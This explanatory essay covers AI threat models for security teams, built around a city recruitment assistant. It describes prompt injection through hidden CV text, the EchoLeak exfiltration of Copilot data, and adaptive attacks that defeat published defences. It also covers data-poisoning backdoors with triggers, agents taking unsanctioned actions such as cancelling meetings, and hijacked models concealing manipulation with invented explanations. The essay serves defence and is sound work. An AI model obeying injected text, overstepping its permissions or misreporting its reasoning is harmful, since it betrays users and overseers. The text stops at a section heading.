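# How AI Changes Threat Models and What Security Beyond Conventional Cybersecurity Requires

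## Threat models and the assumptions of conventional cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting software, networks and data against people who want to read, alter or disable them. Conventional cybersecurity consists of the measures that practitioners have settled on over several decades: controlling who may use what, reviewing code before it goes live, patching flaws, monitoring systems for intrusion, and planning for attacks that succeed. Before choosing among these measures, a security team often writes a threat model, which is a structured account of what it has to protect, from whom, against which routes of attack, and under which assumptions.

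People disagree about how well this way of working carries over to artificial intelligence. Some practitioners and regulators argue that AI changes what needs protecting, who attacks it and how, so conventional cybersecurity has to expand and work alongside rules that protect people's rights. Others argue that AI systems mostly need established security practice, properly applied. Much of the disagreement is about a few assumptions about software and attackers that underlie conventional practice but usually go unstated.

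### What a threat model contains

A threat model begins with assets, which are whatever the owner would mind losing, such as customer records, money or a working service. It then describes the adversaries' goals and abilities, since a lone amateur and a foreign intelligence service require different defences. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it, such as a login page, a file upload or a third-party software library. A trust boundary is a line in the system where a program must check the data or requests that cross it before relying on them. The classic example is the line between a public website and the database behind it.

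In *Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack reduces the process to four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. University of Wisconsin–Madison course material describes what an answer to the first question should include: a list of the users, active components, data and trust boundaries. Shostack recommends starting with that question because a team that knows its own architecture can concentrate on the systems that matter most, while a team that doesn't tends to chase whatever the latest penetration test or compliance check found.

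Tufts University traces the four questions to an earlier book by Shostack. They also became the core of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which a group of practitioners, researchers and authors wrote in 2020. The Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* recommends threat modeling to anyone concerned about a system's privacy, safety and security, at any point in the system's lifetime. That scope is broader than keeping intruders out, which matters because some of the harm that AI systems do involves no intruder.

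Conventional cybersecurity has two standard aids for working out what can go wrong. The older is a set of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody can alter the data or the system's behaviour without authority, and availability means that authorised users can get the service when they need it. The other aid is STRIDE, a checklist named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one was not given). According to Infosecurity Magazine, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE in 1999, and Microsoft popularised it through a book in 2004. A team using it draws a diagram of its system and checks each component and boundary for all six threats.

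### A recruitment system as ordinary software

Take a city government that receives several thousand job applications a year and buys a recruitment assistant to read CVs, rank applicants and book interviews. Suppose at first that the assistant is ordinary software. Applicants fill in a web form and upload a CV, and a parser picks out dates and qualifications. A formula written by the personnel department then awards points, say two for each year of relevant experience and five for a required certificate. A booking module offers interview slots to the ten highest scorers.

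The assets are the applicants' personal details, a ranking that follows the formula, the interview calendar, and a service that stays up until the closing date. Possible adversaries include an applicant who wants a better score, a criminal who wants to sell identities or hold files to ransom, and an employee who wants to help a cousin. They can reach the system through the upload form, the staff login, the links to email and calendar, and the supplier's software updates. Trust boundaries run between the public form and the server, between the server and the database, and between ordinary staff and administrators. Any competent team could then use STRIDE to list the threats in an afternoon.

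| Threat | In the recruitment system | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider logs in as a personnel officer | Strong passwords and a second login factor |
| Tampering | An employee edits a cousin's score in the database | Restricted write access, code review |
| Repudiation | The employee denies having made the edit | Logs that staff cannot alter |
| Information disclosure | A criminal copies the store of CVs | Encryption, access control |
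| Denial of service | Junk traffic blocks the form on the closing date | Traffic filtering, spare capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | A booby-trapped file gives its sender control of the server | Malware scanning, prompt patching |

The table leaves out two problems. An applicant can commit fraud by lying on a CV, which the city deals with by checking certificates. The formula may also be unfair. If it awards points for unbroken employment, people who took time off to care for children will score lower, even though no one has attacked the system and every security property holds. Anyone who reads the formula can at least see this unfairness.

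### What the controls take for granted

Each control in the table depends on an assumption about how software and attackers behave. The most heavily used assumption is that a system can tell code from data. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a badly written web form inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. The separation is not inherent, since computers keep code and data in the same memory, and attackers have exploited that for decades. But engineers have usually been able to restore it because programming languages have a strict grammar.

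Conventional practice also assumes that someone has specified what the software should do and that it will behave the same way each time. Tests and incident replays are useful only if the behavior is repeatable. The main criticism of older methods in the Infosecurity Magazine opinion article is that STRIDE presupposes deterministic software, whereas generative AI produces probabilistic output. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with more than 400 participants. They reported that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Ordinary programs also have irreproducible faults, especially where timing is involved, but engineers treat those as defects to remove.

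Conventional cybersecurity also assumes that flaws can be patched. A programmer traces a flaw to certain lines, rewrites them, tests the result and ships it, and the flaw is gone from every machine that installs the update. In June, NIST (2026) publicised a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as support for a different model of AI security based on continuous monitoring and updating. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the agency's earlier catalogue of attacks and defences, also supports this model. It contrasts today's machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so most defences are empirical. People adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may undo them. Hardly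 any ordinary business software comes with a security proof either, but unlike a machine-learning model, it has specific lines of code that a programmer can repair.

A fourth assumption is that attackers are people with limited time. A small city's payroll office is safe partly because studying its staff and writing each of them a convincing letter would take more time than attackers are willing to spend. Self-spreading worms and password-guessing programs have existed for decades, but they repeat a fixed method and leave the tailoring to humans. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* notes that attackers now use AI to scale up phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up access) and to make deepfakes, while defenders use it to detect and respond to threats.

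The last assumption, that authorised software does not act on its own initiative, is so natural that threat models seldom record it. Access control determines who may do what, but not how they will use their permissions. This has mattered little for programs, because a booking module with the right to send email sends the messages its programmers wrote into it. It has always mattered for human employees, so organisations have safeguards such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Those who think established practice is enough can fairly point out that the same safeguards are available for AI.

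### Language models and agents

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. During training, a program gives the model passages from a very large collection of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding text). For example, training raises the probability of "experience" after "the applicant has ten years of" and lowers the probability of "gravel". Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it reliably responds to questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests.

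No one ever writes a rule for judging a CV. The model's weights determine what it does with one, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

To use the model, a program gives it a text, picks one of the probable next tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Operators can turn the randomness off, which makes the output far more repeatable, but a reworded sentence in a CV may still change the answer, and no document specifies which answer is right. The model also receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, in which only markers distinguish the city's instructions from the applicant's CV. The model has learned a tendency to respect these markers, which is weaker than a parameterised query's guarantee that data won't be treated as part of the command.

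On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes the core of an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, when a surrounding program turns some of that text into action. For example, the model writes a request for free slots next Tuesday in an agreed format. The program recognises the format, looks up the calendar and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, perhaps with a request to send an invitation, and the loop runs until the task is done. Vassilev and colleagues mention web browsing and a command line among the tools. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy such products, emphasises their authority to plan and carry out steps without asking a human again, which may include running code or sending information outside the organisation.

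### The recruitment system with a language model inside

Suppose the city now replaces the parser, the formula and the booking module with an agent, and instructs it in plain English to rank candidates for planning officer against the job description and invite the best ten. The city benefits because a language model can often credit an unusual career, which a formula that counts years of experience cannot do.

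The attack surface changes most in the text of uploaded files, which had looked like the safest part of the system. In the old system, an uploaded file could carry malware, but its text could at worst be untrue. Now that text is input to the component that makes the decision. An applicant can add a line in white type on a white background that tells the assistant to rank this candidate first. This is the simplest form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. A malware scanner will pass the file because it contains no malware. The city needs a trust boundary between its own instructions and the applicant's text, but that boundary lies inside the model, where no engineer can install a check.

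The model also adds new assets to protect. If the city tunes it on past hiring decisions, those records need to stay confidential, and the finished model may reveal parts of them. They also need protection from tampering, because they shape future rankings and someone who can alter them can corrupt the model (data poisoning). The weights are worth stealing, and the city now has to trust the model's supplier too. An applicant who wanted a better score used to need access to the database, but now needs only to edit the application. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "black-box" when the attacker has little or no knowledge of how the system works and uses the same interface as normal users. They rate such attacks the most practical kind.

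Even defining integrity becomes harder. A tampered ranking used to be one that differed from the formula's result, but no independent correct ranking exists to compare with the model's. The city may therefore not notice that an attack has succeeded, and a rejected applicant who complains will have trouble showing that something went wrong. An unfair tendency is also harder to see, because the model has no line awarding points for unbroken employment that someone could read and delete.

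Yet most of the STRIDE table still applies. Criminals will still steal passwords, copy databases and flood the web form, and the old controls work against them as before. In a request for information about agent security in the Federal Register (2026), NIST separates risks that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication and faulty memory management, from those that come from the machine-learning model inside them. It also observes that some organisations already protect their agents with established methods. These include least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, and zero-trust architecture, in which no request counts as safe merely because of where it comes from. Least privilege would help a good deal in the city's case, since an agent that can propose interviews but not send email cannot send a bad email. The agent could still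 put the wrong person at the top of the list, because ranking is its task, and no limit on permissions can prevent that and leave the assistant useful.

The article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that generative AI breaks traditional threat modelling, yet it keeps all four of the method's questions and attaches a newer framework to each. Its evidence supports the claim that the old answers are out of date, but gives no reason to abandon the method.

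### NIST's taxonomy, and the label "SI"

For the attacks that come from the model itself, the nearest thing to a standard vocabulary is NIST's series on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning systems. The newest edition, by Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a draft of 9 November 2026 with the number SP 2400-102. Its keywords name four families of attack:

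- **Data poisoning:** altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
- **Evasion:** altering an input so that a finished model gets it wrong.
- **Privacy breach:** extracting private data, or details of the model, that the owner meant to keep back.
- **Abuse:** turning a system to harmful purposes that its makers did not intend.

Some of these concerns are old. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006 and 2008, against programs that learned to recognise computer worms and spam. Their 2025 edition, on which the draft builds, groups attacks mainly by what they violate: availability, integrity, privacy, or the developer's limits on misuse. Supply chain attacks have a separate heading. The scheme borrows from conventional security, but where a conventional taxonomy would have "confidentiality", researchers in this field tend to write "privacy", both for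 secrets about the model and for the personal data of people in the training set. Prompt injection appears in the 2025 index under four of those headings, because an attacker who can steer a model can use it to leak data, falsify results, disrupt the service or get round its safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

In its announcement, NIST (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which have a separate index. The agency is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so the categories may still change.

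The NIST draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where older documents used "AI". The term comes from an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, federal agencies must use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, but need not change earlier ones. The order gives SI the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US statute, and asks for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days. For now the label implies no level of capability, so it covers both the city's CV reader and the most powerful model in existence. The NIST draft's abstract shows how little else has changed, since three of its sentences match the 2025 abstract word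 for word except that "AI systems" has become "SI systems".

### Target, tool and source of harm

AI can enter a threat model in three roles. It is a target when someone attacks the AI system, as the applicant with the white text does. It is a tool when an attacker uses it against another system, such as by writing a message that imitates the city's personnel director. It is the source of harm when it does damage that no attacker asked for.

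NIST's guidance addressed AI as the source of an incident later than it addressed AI as a target or a tool. In December 2025 NIST released the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft has three focus areas: securing AI components, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. These cover AI as a target and as a tool for both attackers and defenders, but no heading names AI as the source. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency filled this gap with guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions, without instruction, that breach the limits its operator has set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target,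 while a control incident originates in the AI system. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a similar plan for NIST's main guide to incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still cause harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision.

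The roles can be hard to separate in an investigation. For example, the city's assistant might fail to find ten free slots and cancel a week of other people's meetings to make room. If it did so with no prompting beyond its task, this is a control incident under the agencies' definition, provided the action is significant enough. If it was following an instruction hidden in a CV, the action counts as instructed, and the assistant was the target of an attack. The calendar looks the same in both cases, so the city needs a record of everything the model read to tell them apart. It may not be able to reproduce what happened by running the model again. Mayer Brown warns that companies and their suppliers now have to settle whether such an event is a security incident, a product defect or an inherent limit of the technology, and who pays in each case.

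## Prompt injection and the loss of the line between data and instructions

The city's recruitment assistant can follow an instruction hidden in a CV because its language model receives the city's instructions and the applicant's text through the same channel. Engineers have found ways to reduce the danger, but they have not yet found a way to keep the two separate.

### How an instruction and a CV become one input

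When the assistant reaches an applicant, the surrounding program assembles a single text. It begins with the city's instructions to score the person from 0 to 100 against the job description and give reasons. The job description follows, then the words that a converter extracted from the uploaded file. The converter discards most of the formatting, so white type on a white page looks like any other text. The program puts markers between the parts and splits the whole text into tokens. The model receives these as numbers from one fixed vocabulary, so the word "experience" gets the same number whether the city or the applicant wrote it.

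The model then predicts the next token from the entire sequence. With *s* as the city's instructions and *d* as the CV, it computes *p*(next token | *s*, *d*), using the same weights for both parts. No rule in that computation makes the model treat *d* only as information and take orders only from *s*. An applicant usually can't forge the markers, because careful developers strip them out of uploaded text. But the model learned to respect them from many examples in which it should follow text in one position and ignore orders in another, and each example shifted the probabilities only a little. After enough examples, an order inside a CV rarely works, but the probability doesn't reach zero, and nobody can read the weights to find the wordings for which it is still high.

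Even with better markers, a difficulty would remain because the city wants the CV to influence the output. "I led the redesign of the harbour district" should raise the score, but a line telling the assistant to award 100 points should not. Both affect the model in the same way, by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Sentences like "recruiters consistently rank me first" fall somewhere in between, since an honest but boastful applicant might write them. Telling these apart requires a judgement about meaning, which the model under attack has to make itself.

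### Where the comparison with SQL breaks down

The obvious precedent is SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. The database parses the command with a placeholder for the website visitor's text, and settles on a plan before the text is inserted. The text can then affect which rows the plan returns, but not the plan itself. This defence is complete because the database never has to interpret the meaning of the text.

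In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. He had noticed that many people with web security experience assumed the two were alike. SQL injection is related to cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, and engineers can fix the root cause of each by separating data from instructions. Some ARM processors, for instance, tag each piece of memory with its purpose and enforce the tag. A language model only predicts the next token, so he regards detectors, special training and the marking of data as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one.

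He suggests an older category instead, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so the system's owner has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and accept the remaining risk. If that risk is intolerable, he says, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

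David C says it is very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, but his argument rests on how current models work and is not a proof. It might not apply to a future design that kept the origin of every token separate throughout the computation, though such a design would still have to let the CV's content affect its output. The history of SQL injection is a bad guide to fixing prompt injection, but it shows fairly well what happens when developers adopt a technology before they know how to protect it. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites without protection, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. David C expects a similar wave if organisations now embed language models just as carelessly.

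### Direct and indirect injection, and the CV again

In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model directly and tries to override the operator's instructions, as when a visitor persuades the chatbot on the city's jobs page to recite its confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a document, email or web page for the model to read while working for someone else. The attacker may have no access to the AI system. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit the distinction to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and to Greshake and colleagues (2023). In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules.

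Indirect injection changes the threat model more, because anyone who can get the model to read a document becomes a possible attacker, and the victim may have done nothing unwise. The doctored CV is one example, and David C uses nearly the same one.

Suppose 300 people apply to be planning officer, and the assistant would give one of them 58 points, ranking her 140th. She adds a line in white type to her application, and the assistant instead gives her 97 points, which puts her in the top ten, and sends her an invitation. The applicant who would have been tenth is now eleventh and doesn't get one.

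An investigator would find very few of the usual traces of an intrusion. The applicant used the public form as the city intended, nobody logged in to someone else's account, and the server ran the supplier's code unaltered. The database holds the score that the model produced. The assistant also stayed within its permissions, since scoring applicants is its job. On the STRIDE checklist, the event is a sort of tampering, or perhaps elevation of privilege, because an applicant gained the power to set a score. But the usual controls against tampering protect the database, which nobody tampered with.

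The best evidence is the text that the converter extracted, if the city kept it. The model's written reasons are less helpful because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, a compromised model may leave the manipulation out of its final answer and even make up a plausible explanation for what it did. A personnel officer who reads a fluent paragraph about the candidate's strengths has no reason to look further.

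A simple control would catch this applicant by comparing the words a human can see on the page with the words the converter extracts and flagging any difference. But it would miss an instruction in ordinary black type on page four that is worded as a note about processing the form. Blocking known phrases is little better because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to reword an attack.

### EchoLeak: an email that reached internal files

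The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions from their own email and files. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and needed no account or malware. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. It might then put confidential material into its answer in a form that the employee's own software transmitted to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything, and the attack could expose whatever Copilot could read for that employee.

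The first trust boundary to fail was between text from outside the organisation and the organisation's own material. Copilot placed both in the same input and handled them with the employee's full reading rights. A later boundary, between Copilot's answer and the internet, also failed. The researchers got past all of Microsoft's defences at both points, including a detector for injected instructions, a filter on links in answers, and a restriction on which outside addresses the display could contact.

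Much of this case supports the view that securing AI mostly requires established practice. Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to controls in NIST's existing catalogue for government systems, including least privilege and enforced limits on where information may flow. Closing the route by which the data left is familiar work for any web security team, and it would have stopped the leak even though the model remained vulnerable to injected instructions.

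Microsoft deployed its fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection used for concrete data theft in a production system, but Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers, which suggests that only researchers carried it out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. In that attack, an email caused Copilot to gather data from the inbox, but unlike with EchoLeak, the user had to click a link to send it.

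Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two scans of the public web for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. Google searched an archive of two to three billion pages a month, and the security firm Forcepoint searched for telltale phrases. Many of the instructions they found were pranks or harmless requests, such as asking an AI to tweet like a bird. Others tried to manipulate search results, extract access keys or delete files, and one gave complete instructions for a PayPal payment to any agent able to make it. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and suspects shared tools. The Google scan covered static sites such as blogs and forums, so it does not measure attacks through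 private email or CVs.

### Defences that fail when the attacker adapts

Many developers have tried to block injected instructions outright, and for a time their published results looked very good. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of them against prompt injection and the rest against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's safety rules. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence.

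Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes wordings, tries them against the defended model, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the scores to produce the next batch. In some versions a language model rewrites the more promising candidates, and in others the attacking model is trained on its successes. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

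Most of the 12 defences gave way more than 90% of the time, though the majority had originally reported rates near zero. The defences were of four types:

- **Wording the prompt more carefully.** Two methods that mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks. Against adaptive attacks both failed more than 95% of the time.
- **Training the model on examples of attacks.** One such model went from 2% to 96%.
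- **Placing a separate detector in front of the model.** Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71%.
- **Hiding a check that the attacker does not know about.** One of these failed 76% of the time against an attacker ignorant of the method and 95% against one who had read the paper.

The team compared automated search with human participants directly on a subset of cases. Automated search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

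These percentages measure how often a determined attacker eventually gets through, not the odds that a single doctored CV will work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and when attacking detectors, the program could see the detector's confidence score, which no job applicant would have. They warn against comparing the 12 figures with one another, because each defence was evaluated with its own test. They also think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, who probably make up most of the people tempted to doctor a CV. But the results show that a buyer can learn very little about how a defence will handle new attacks from a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of old ones.

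### What the 2026 success rates count

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal under stated test conditions. Those conditions vary enough to change what the rate means. Dziemian and colleagues describe a large public competition in which Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, invited people to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent a legitimate task and the attacker one place to insert text. In one, the agent checks a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker's text, inside a marketing email, has to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In seven others, only the action counted, and in the remaining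 two, only the answer.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of the roughly 67,600 that participants formally submitted for judging. Every model failed some of the time. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several developers' models, which suggests that the models share a weakness.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single exchange, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. An outsider would have to guess both. But participants could not develop an attack over several exchanges, as a real attacker might. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies whose models were in the contest, though participants saw only anonymised model names.

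Developers now report injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks saved from Gray Swan's contests earlier in the year. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give Anthropic's results for agents that operate a web browser.

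| Test | What the figure counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open contest, Dziemian and colleagues | Successes as a share of all attempts | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Saved contest attacks, OpenAI | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra), 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Schneier on Security | Chance of success in 1 attempt, and within 15 | 0.2% and 2.0% (Claude Opus 5); 20.0% within 15 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
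| Browser agent, VentureBeat | Share of attempts, without and with added safeguards | 31.5% and 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Browser agent, The Decoder | Success across 129 scenarios | 0% (Claude Opus 5) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both score 8.5%, but Astra did far better because its figure is the chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, while Gemini's is the rate per attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 27.0% in OpenAI's document and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so the two tests must differ in their attacks or settings, and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they show quick progress. Astra's rate is about two thirds lower than its predecessor's, and Opus 5 lowered Anthropic's from 5.5% to 2.0%.

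It is less certain how much of that progress would hold against an adaptive attacker. The attacks in OpenAI's external test come from contests that ended by April, months before Astra's release, so the test is the kind of fixed list that Nasr and colleagues distrust. OpenAI also tests with its own automated attacker, and by that measure Astra resists indirect injection in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. But OpenAI trains its models against the same family of attacker, so the result may overstate their resistance.

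The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. In a February test that VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of success rose steeply with repeated attempts. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, but if those were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

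None of these figures covers an organisation's complete system, with its own documents, permissions and filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Gray Swan's newest contest, a three-week bug bounty that comes closer by targeting agents together with the production software around them.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

David C advises designers to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to ask what the attacker would then control, which is every tool the model can call. He therefore relies mainly on safeguards in ordinary software, which work the same way however persuasive the text is. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, a stranger who emails the city can't read its personnel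 files, so a model shouldn't be able to read them while it is processing the stranger's email.

One way to apply this is to keep all untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes plans. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on such designs. Their system, CaMeL, splits the work between two models and a conventional program. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes the steps. The reading model receives the untrusted documents but has no tools and can only return values such as a date or a name. The program carries out the steps, tracks where each value came from, and checks it against a policy before acting on it.

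In the recruitment system, the planner would write something like "score each CV, sort the scores, take the top ten, and send each of those people an invitation at the address on their form." A line hidden in a CV cannot add a step to that list, so it cannot make the assistant email out the other applicants' details. It can still make the reading model return a score of 97 instead of the correct 58, in which case the program will sort the scores correctly but the wrong person will get an interview.

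Microsoft's FIDES has a related aim. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it uses information flow control, which means labelling data by sensitivity or origin and having software restrict where the data can go based on its label.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that needs no special architecture. Until developers can reliably detect injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions should require human approval or another reliable check. EchoLeak shows why the combination is dangerous. Copilot read outside email and had access to internal files, and data could leave through the display of its answer.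 A designer might have overlooked that route because Copilot could not send email by itself.

The recruitment assistant has all three properties, since it reads CVs from strangers, consults the personnel calendar and sends invitations. The simplest remedy is to let it draft the invitations and have a member of staff send them. Meta concedes that people sometimes approve such requests without looking, and that the rule does not cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. A false ranking would fall into that class, although it could be serious for a candidate who misses an interview because of it.

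All these designs make an agent less useful. A planner that never reads the documents cannot handle a request like "do whatever the director's email asks", because the steps depend on the email. Human approval takes time, and Meta admits that it doesn't suit agents that run in the background. An agent that accepts messages only from trusted senders will ignore some that its owner wanted it to read. Meta describes these trade-offs without measuring them, so a buyer can't tell from its guidance how many tasks an agent would no longer be able to do.

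Most of the techniques in these defences predate language models, including least privilege, isolated test environments, approval by a second person, and information flow control, which military systems used decades ago. Some programming languages have long been able to mark any value that came from outside and refuse to use it in a sensitive command, which is close to what CaMeL's program does. Meta calls its rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute, and the NCSC says in separate guidance that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply to machine learning. But designers now have to apply these techniques in a different place. They used to put the trusted program on one side of the boundary and the outsider's data on the other, and now they have to treat the program's central component as untrusted once it reads the data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026)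 draws a similar conclusion about access control, that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there.

The city has fewer ways to protect the ranking itself. It can score each CV in a separate session, so that one applicant's text cannot lower another's marks. It can have the reading model extract only fixed facts, such as years of experience and certificates, and let a formula do the scoring. An applicant could then do little more than lie about facts the city already checks, but the scores would no longer reflect the value of an unusual career, which was the city's reason for buying the assistant. Or the city can keep the model's judgement and have a personnel officer read the ten winning CVs and a random sample of the rejected ones, which would use up some of the staff time the assistant was meant to save.

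## Corrupting and copying trained models

The city's safeguards against doctored CVs all assume that the supplier delivered a sound model. Someone who wants lasting influence over hiring could instead tamper with the model while the supplier is building it. A competitor might simply want a copy of the model. Security teams have long dealt with sabotage and theft of software, but a trained model is an unusual thing to protect.

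A trained model's behaviour comes mostly from text that its owner did not write and could never read in full. A programmer who suspects sabotage in an ordinary program can compare two versions line by line, but retraining a model changes billions of weights at once, so a comparison reveals very little. The result of all the developer's spending on data, staff and computing is also a file that can be copied. A model with 13 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

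### How poisoned data create a backdoor

Data poisoning works through the normal training process. Suppose the supplier tunes the recruitment assistant on 20,000 old CVs, each with a recruiter's score. A contractor who prepares the data adds 200 invented CVs that all list a course at the fictitious "Harbour Institute of Civic Studies", and gives each one 95 points whatever else it contains. Whenever the training program processes one of these CVs, it adjusts the weights slightly to make a high score more probable after that name. The genuine CVs never mention the institute, so training on them doesn't directly counteract this association, and it keeps the model's treatment of other applicants much the same.

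The model now has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Anyone who knows the name can add the course to a CV and get a high score. The CV contains no instructions or white text, so checks for prompt injection will find nothing. The city's acceptance tests will probably miss the backdoor too, because nobody would think to test an institute that doesn't exist. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known example from image recognition, in which a model identifies ordinary stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a yellow square on it.

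### How many documents an attacker needs

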